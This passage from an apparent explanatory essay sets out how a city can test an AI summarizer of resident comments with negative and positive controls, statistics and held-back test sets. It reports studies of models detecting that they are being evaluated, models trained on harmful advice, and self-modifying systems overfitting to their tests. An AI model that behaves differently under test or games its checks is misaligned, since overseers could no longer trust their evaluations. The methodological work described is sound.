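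For the positive controls, the city rewrites the comments so that 90% of them put the same value first. It also makes sets with 50% and 65% support to see how the program handles partial agreement. Kaplan did the equivalent by training models on medical advice and controlling how much of it was harmful, from none to all.

### Fixing the rules and running the program

Before any runs, the city writes down its rules. A run counts as convergence only if the statement puts one value above the others and the estimated support is at least 70%. "Residents love their parks" doesn't count because it doesn't compare values. The city will use the program only if the negative controls rule out a false convergence rate of 15% or more and the program finds agreement in at least three quarters of the positive controls.

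The estimate of support needs its own check. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* reports that off-the-shelf language models' ratings of summaries never correlated above 0.4 with people's ratings. City staff should therefore count the supporters in a sample of the real comments by hand. Kaplan argues that a judge's errors cancel out in a comparison if they are the same on both sides. If the city's model overestimates support by the same amount everywhere, the city can still compare the real comments with the controls, but it can't announce that 78% of residents agree.

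The city then runs the real comments through the program among the controls, under a code number. It must process each control in the same way as the real comments. Suppose the program falsely converges in 7% of single runs, but the city runs the real comments five times and keeps the highest estimate. If the runs vary independently, the chance of a false report rises to 30%, and the city would not detect this increase if it ran each control only once.

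The test must also use the same settings the program will run with. Kaplan trained one model on medical advice that was 75% harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers to questions about self-interest were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, it gave the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often. If a city tests its program with reasoning on and later switches reasoning off to save money, the test no longer applies. The test also no longer applies if the model's maker updates it without changing its name, so the city should rerun the controls from time to time.

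### Reading the numbers

Suppose the city gets these results:

| Comments that put the same value first | Runs | Runs that report a shared value | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (negative controls) | 200 | 14 | 7% |
| 50% | 100 | 19 | 19% |
| 65% | 100 | 41 | 41% |
| 90% (positive controls) | 100 | 80 | 80% |

The false convergence rate is 7%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 11%, so the program meets the city's standard. A much smaller test would have measured the true rate less precisely. If the city had done only 20 runs and seen no false reports, the true rate could still have been about 14%, because a program with that rate has about a 5% chance of producing no false reports in 20 runs.

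A report of a shared value is about 11 times as likely when 90% of the comments agree as when they are evenly split (80% versus 7%). Given the number of runs, this ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 19. But the report is only about twice as likely with 90% support as with 65%. A report is therefore good evidence that one value has wide support, but it does little to show that the support exceeds 70%.

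How far the city should trust a report also depends on how often residents agree in the first place. Imagine 1,000 consultations that either have strong agreement or none:

- If 500 have strong agreement, the program correctly reports it in 400 and falsely reports it in 35 of the others. About 92% of its reports are right.
- If only 100 have strong agreement, it correctly reports 80 and falsely reports 63. Only 56% of its reports are right.

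A "no shared priority found" result is weaker evidence. The program reports this in 93% of runs without agreement and 20% of runs with strong agreement, so the result is less than five times as likely without agreement as with strong agreement.

These rates use only whether an estimate reached 70%. The city can also use the size of the estimate by ranking the real comments among the controls. Suppose the program estimates 78% support in the real comments, and 3 of the 200 negative controls score at least that high. Then

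p = (1 + controls at least as high) / (1 + number of controls) = 4/201 = 0.02

If the real comments contained no more agreement than the controls, they would be equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 201st, and would rank in the top four about 2% of the time. That 2% is not the probability that residents disagree. The method assumes that real comments without a shared value would score like the controls but, unlike the calibration that epidemiologists use, it doesn't assume that the control scores follow a bell curve.

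People often leave out the two ones in the formula and get a p-value of zero when no control scores as high as the real data. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows why this is a mistake. If researchers test 30,000 genes against 1,000 random shufflings each, about 30 genes will score higher than every shuffling by chance, even if no gene has an effect. A p-value of zero would make those 30 false positives look certain. With 200 controls, the lowest p-value the city can report is 1/201, or about 0.005.

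### When a pass or a failure is misleading

A program can pass because the controls look nothing like real comments, as with a page of random letters. A model might also recognise more lifelike controls as a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that all six open-weight models it examined had internal activity that distinguished test questions from ordinary chats. At the best layer of each network, this signal ranked a random test question above a random chat more than 70% of the time. Some of the signal may reflect differences in subject and style between the test questions and the chats. At least 93.9% of each model's written answers gave no sign that the model had noticed a test, so the city can't rely on the answers to show whether it has.

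Heidari and colleagues also describe an outside evaluator who declined to assess a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often. The city can check for this problem by showing people one real set of comments and one control set and asking which is real. If they do much better than chance, the controls need more work. Kaplan had two language models rate how test-like each of his questions looked. The most test-like questions did not give different results, though he could not rule out the problem entirely.

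Realistic controls can still lack a pattern in the real comments that misleads the model. Suppose residents who want quiet write long letters, while those who want sport write a line or two. A model that gives more weight to long comments would overestimate the support for quiet. The city's controls would not reveal this error, because the city assigned the values at random, which spread the long letters evenly across all five. The city also needs some controls in which the longest 100 comments all favour the same value.

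The city can also test its controls by breaking the program on purpose. It could tell the model to ignore every comment under 50 words and rerun the 200 negative controls. If the false convergence rate stays at 7%, those controls cannot detect that fault.

The easiest way to pass a negative control is to always abstain. The positive controls catch this, but a program can also be too cautious while still answering some questions. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures that have to be read together: coverage, the share of questions that a system answers, and selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. It combines them in a score that, for a chosen threshold τ, gives 1 − τ for a correct answer, −τ for a wrong answer and zero for an abstention. Answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being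 right is greater than τ.

Suppose the city sets τ at 0.75 because a false announcement would do three times as much harm as a correct one does good. If half of all consultations have real agreement, 92% of the program's reports are right, so the program is worth using. If only one in ten does, 56% are right, so the city would do better to abstain every time.

Terven and colleagues found something similar with a language model that answered factual questions. They trained a second component to decide which answers to release. On one set of questions, the component raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the share of wrong answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set, it scored worse than always abstaining. A program that abstains sensibly on comments about parks may therefore do badly on comments about policing. The city should build new controls before using it there.

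A model can't score well by always abstaining if the benchmark mixes questions that have answers with questions that don't. *AbstentionBench* (2025) uses such a mix, and leading models struggled with it, including on questions that have no universally agreed answer. Larger models did hardly any better. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a model trained to reply "I don't know" where appropriate. The model also gives this reply to questions that have an answer but are too hard for it. The program should therefore report "residents disagree" and "the program couldn't tell" separately, because they are very different findings for the city.

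A failure can also be misleading if the control contained real agreement. The city's rewriting changes which value each resident puts first but may leave their reasons unchanged. One resident wants quiet so that her baby can sleep, and another wants wildlife so that his children can see ducks. If most comments give reasons like these, "Residents put children first" is a fair summary, even though only 100 of them name children's play. If 6 of the 14 false reports are of this kind, excluding them lowers the false convergence rate from 7% to 4%.

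This correction always makes the program look better, so the city should have reviewers apply a rule it wrote before the runs, and publish both rates. Even experienced researchers get controls wrong. *Negative controls and how to use them* cites a 2016 paper by Hauben, Aronson and Ferner, who found evidence of errors in a set of "gold standard" negative controls for drug safety. The guidance also recommends that when researchers abandon a method because of a failed control, they publish the results so that others can check whether the control was at fault.

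### Repairing a program until it passes

Suppose the first version of the city's program had failed, with 60 false reports in 200 runs. The designers would change the instructions and try again, perhaps many times. Arbital's warning about coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies here. If a version passes after a dozen tries, it is probably the first whose remaining flaws the test doesn't detect.

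Luck is part of the reason. If the city tests each version on only six controls and accepts any version that gives no false reports, a version that falsely converges 18% of the time passes about 30% of the time. If the designers try twelve such versions, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.7¹², or 98.6%. Successive repairs usually resemble one another, so the real figure would be somewhat lower, but the city would still be likely to accept a bad program.

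A larger test mostly solves this. If the city uses 200 controls and allows up to 14 false reports, the chance that any of the twelve versions passes is less than one in a thousand. This calculation assumes that the designers don't use the failures to guide their repairs, but designers normally do. After reading the failed runs, a designer might add the instruction "If five values have about equal support, report no shared priority". The program would then pass all 200 controls, but it might still report a shared value when residents split 45% to 35% to 20%. None of the controls has a split like that, so rerunning them would not reveal the problem.

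*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies this process in AI systems that repeatedly modify a program and keep the changes that score well. It gives three reasons why such a system might accept a useless change: the system picks the luckiest of several candidates, runs so many tests that some are bound to be wrong, and adapts later candidates to earlier results on the same data. In the paper's experiments, a language model worked for 200 rounds on a program that classified land by forest type, proposing up to eight changes per round. With existing methods, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes were not real improvements.

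Picking the best version also makes its score look better than it is. If twelve versions all actually have a 10% false convergence rate, and each is run 200 times, the best will typically show a rate of about 6.5%. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) deals with this by repeatedly splitting the test items in two, using one part to choose a version and the other to score it.

The city can protect itself by holding back some controls. Before the first test, it makes 400 control sets and gives 200 to someone outside the design team. The designers can study the other 200 freely. When they think a version is ready, the outsider runs it on the held-back controls and tells them only whether it passed.

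The test should return only pass or fail, because a designer who sees which controls failed can tailor the program to them. Sun and colleagues returned only the decision on each change and applied a stricter standard of proof, and none of their acceptances turned out to be false. Their final program was within 0.04 percentage points of the best one from any other method. Arbital suggests a similar restriction on checks of CEV's result, such as the one by Yudkowsky's Last Judge. The programmers would learn only whether to proceed or stop, which would keep them from replacing an outcome they dislike with one they prefer. The city's designers might be tempted to do the same, so they shouldn't see the statement about the real comments until a version has passed.

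A designer learns something about the held-back controls even from a bare pass or fail, and after eleven fails knows eleven approaches that don't work. Sun and colleagues allow for this by requiring stronger evidence in each successive round. Adapted to the city's case, with a total error risk of 5%, their rule would let the first version pass with up to 18 false reports in 200, but the twelfth with no more than 12. The program in the example, with 14, would pass only as one of the first seven versions. A good program that arrives late may therefore fail unless the city pays for more controls.

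Researchers disagree about how quickly reuse makes a held-back test unreliable. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) reported that in Kaggle data science competitions, where entrants submit many versions against the same hidden data, scores frequently overstated performance on fresh data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposed a method for reusing such a test safely. But Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, cite a later analysis of more than 100 Kaggle competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting.

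Their own results are less reassuring for tests that report several scores. They attacked four benchmarks for language models by submitting thousands of random combinations of existing models and using the feedback to build a final entry. When they saw an overall score only if it set a new record, the final entry came first on the reused test but not on fresh questions in an average of 48.5% of trials. When they also saw scores on separate tasks, the figure was 95.2%. The attack was deliberate and used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, so it is weak evidence about a dozen honest repairs. But it suggests that the outsider shouldn't give the designers separate scores for false convergence, neutrality and coverage of minority views, even though the designers would find them useful.

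Keeping controls secret also can't fix gaps in the method used to make them. If the city makes all 400 sets by the same method, the held-back half has the same gaps as the half that the designers studied. None of the 400 would link long letters to one value or contain a 45–35–20 split, so a program could pass on both halves and still have the kind of hidden flaw that Arbital describes. At least some of the held-back controls should therefore come from people who did not write the others, and should use a different kind of input, such as a divided group that has heard the same false rumour. If the program fails on those, the city can repair it again, but it will need new controls to test the repair.
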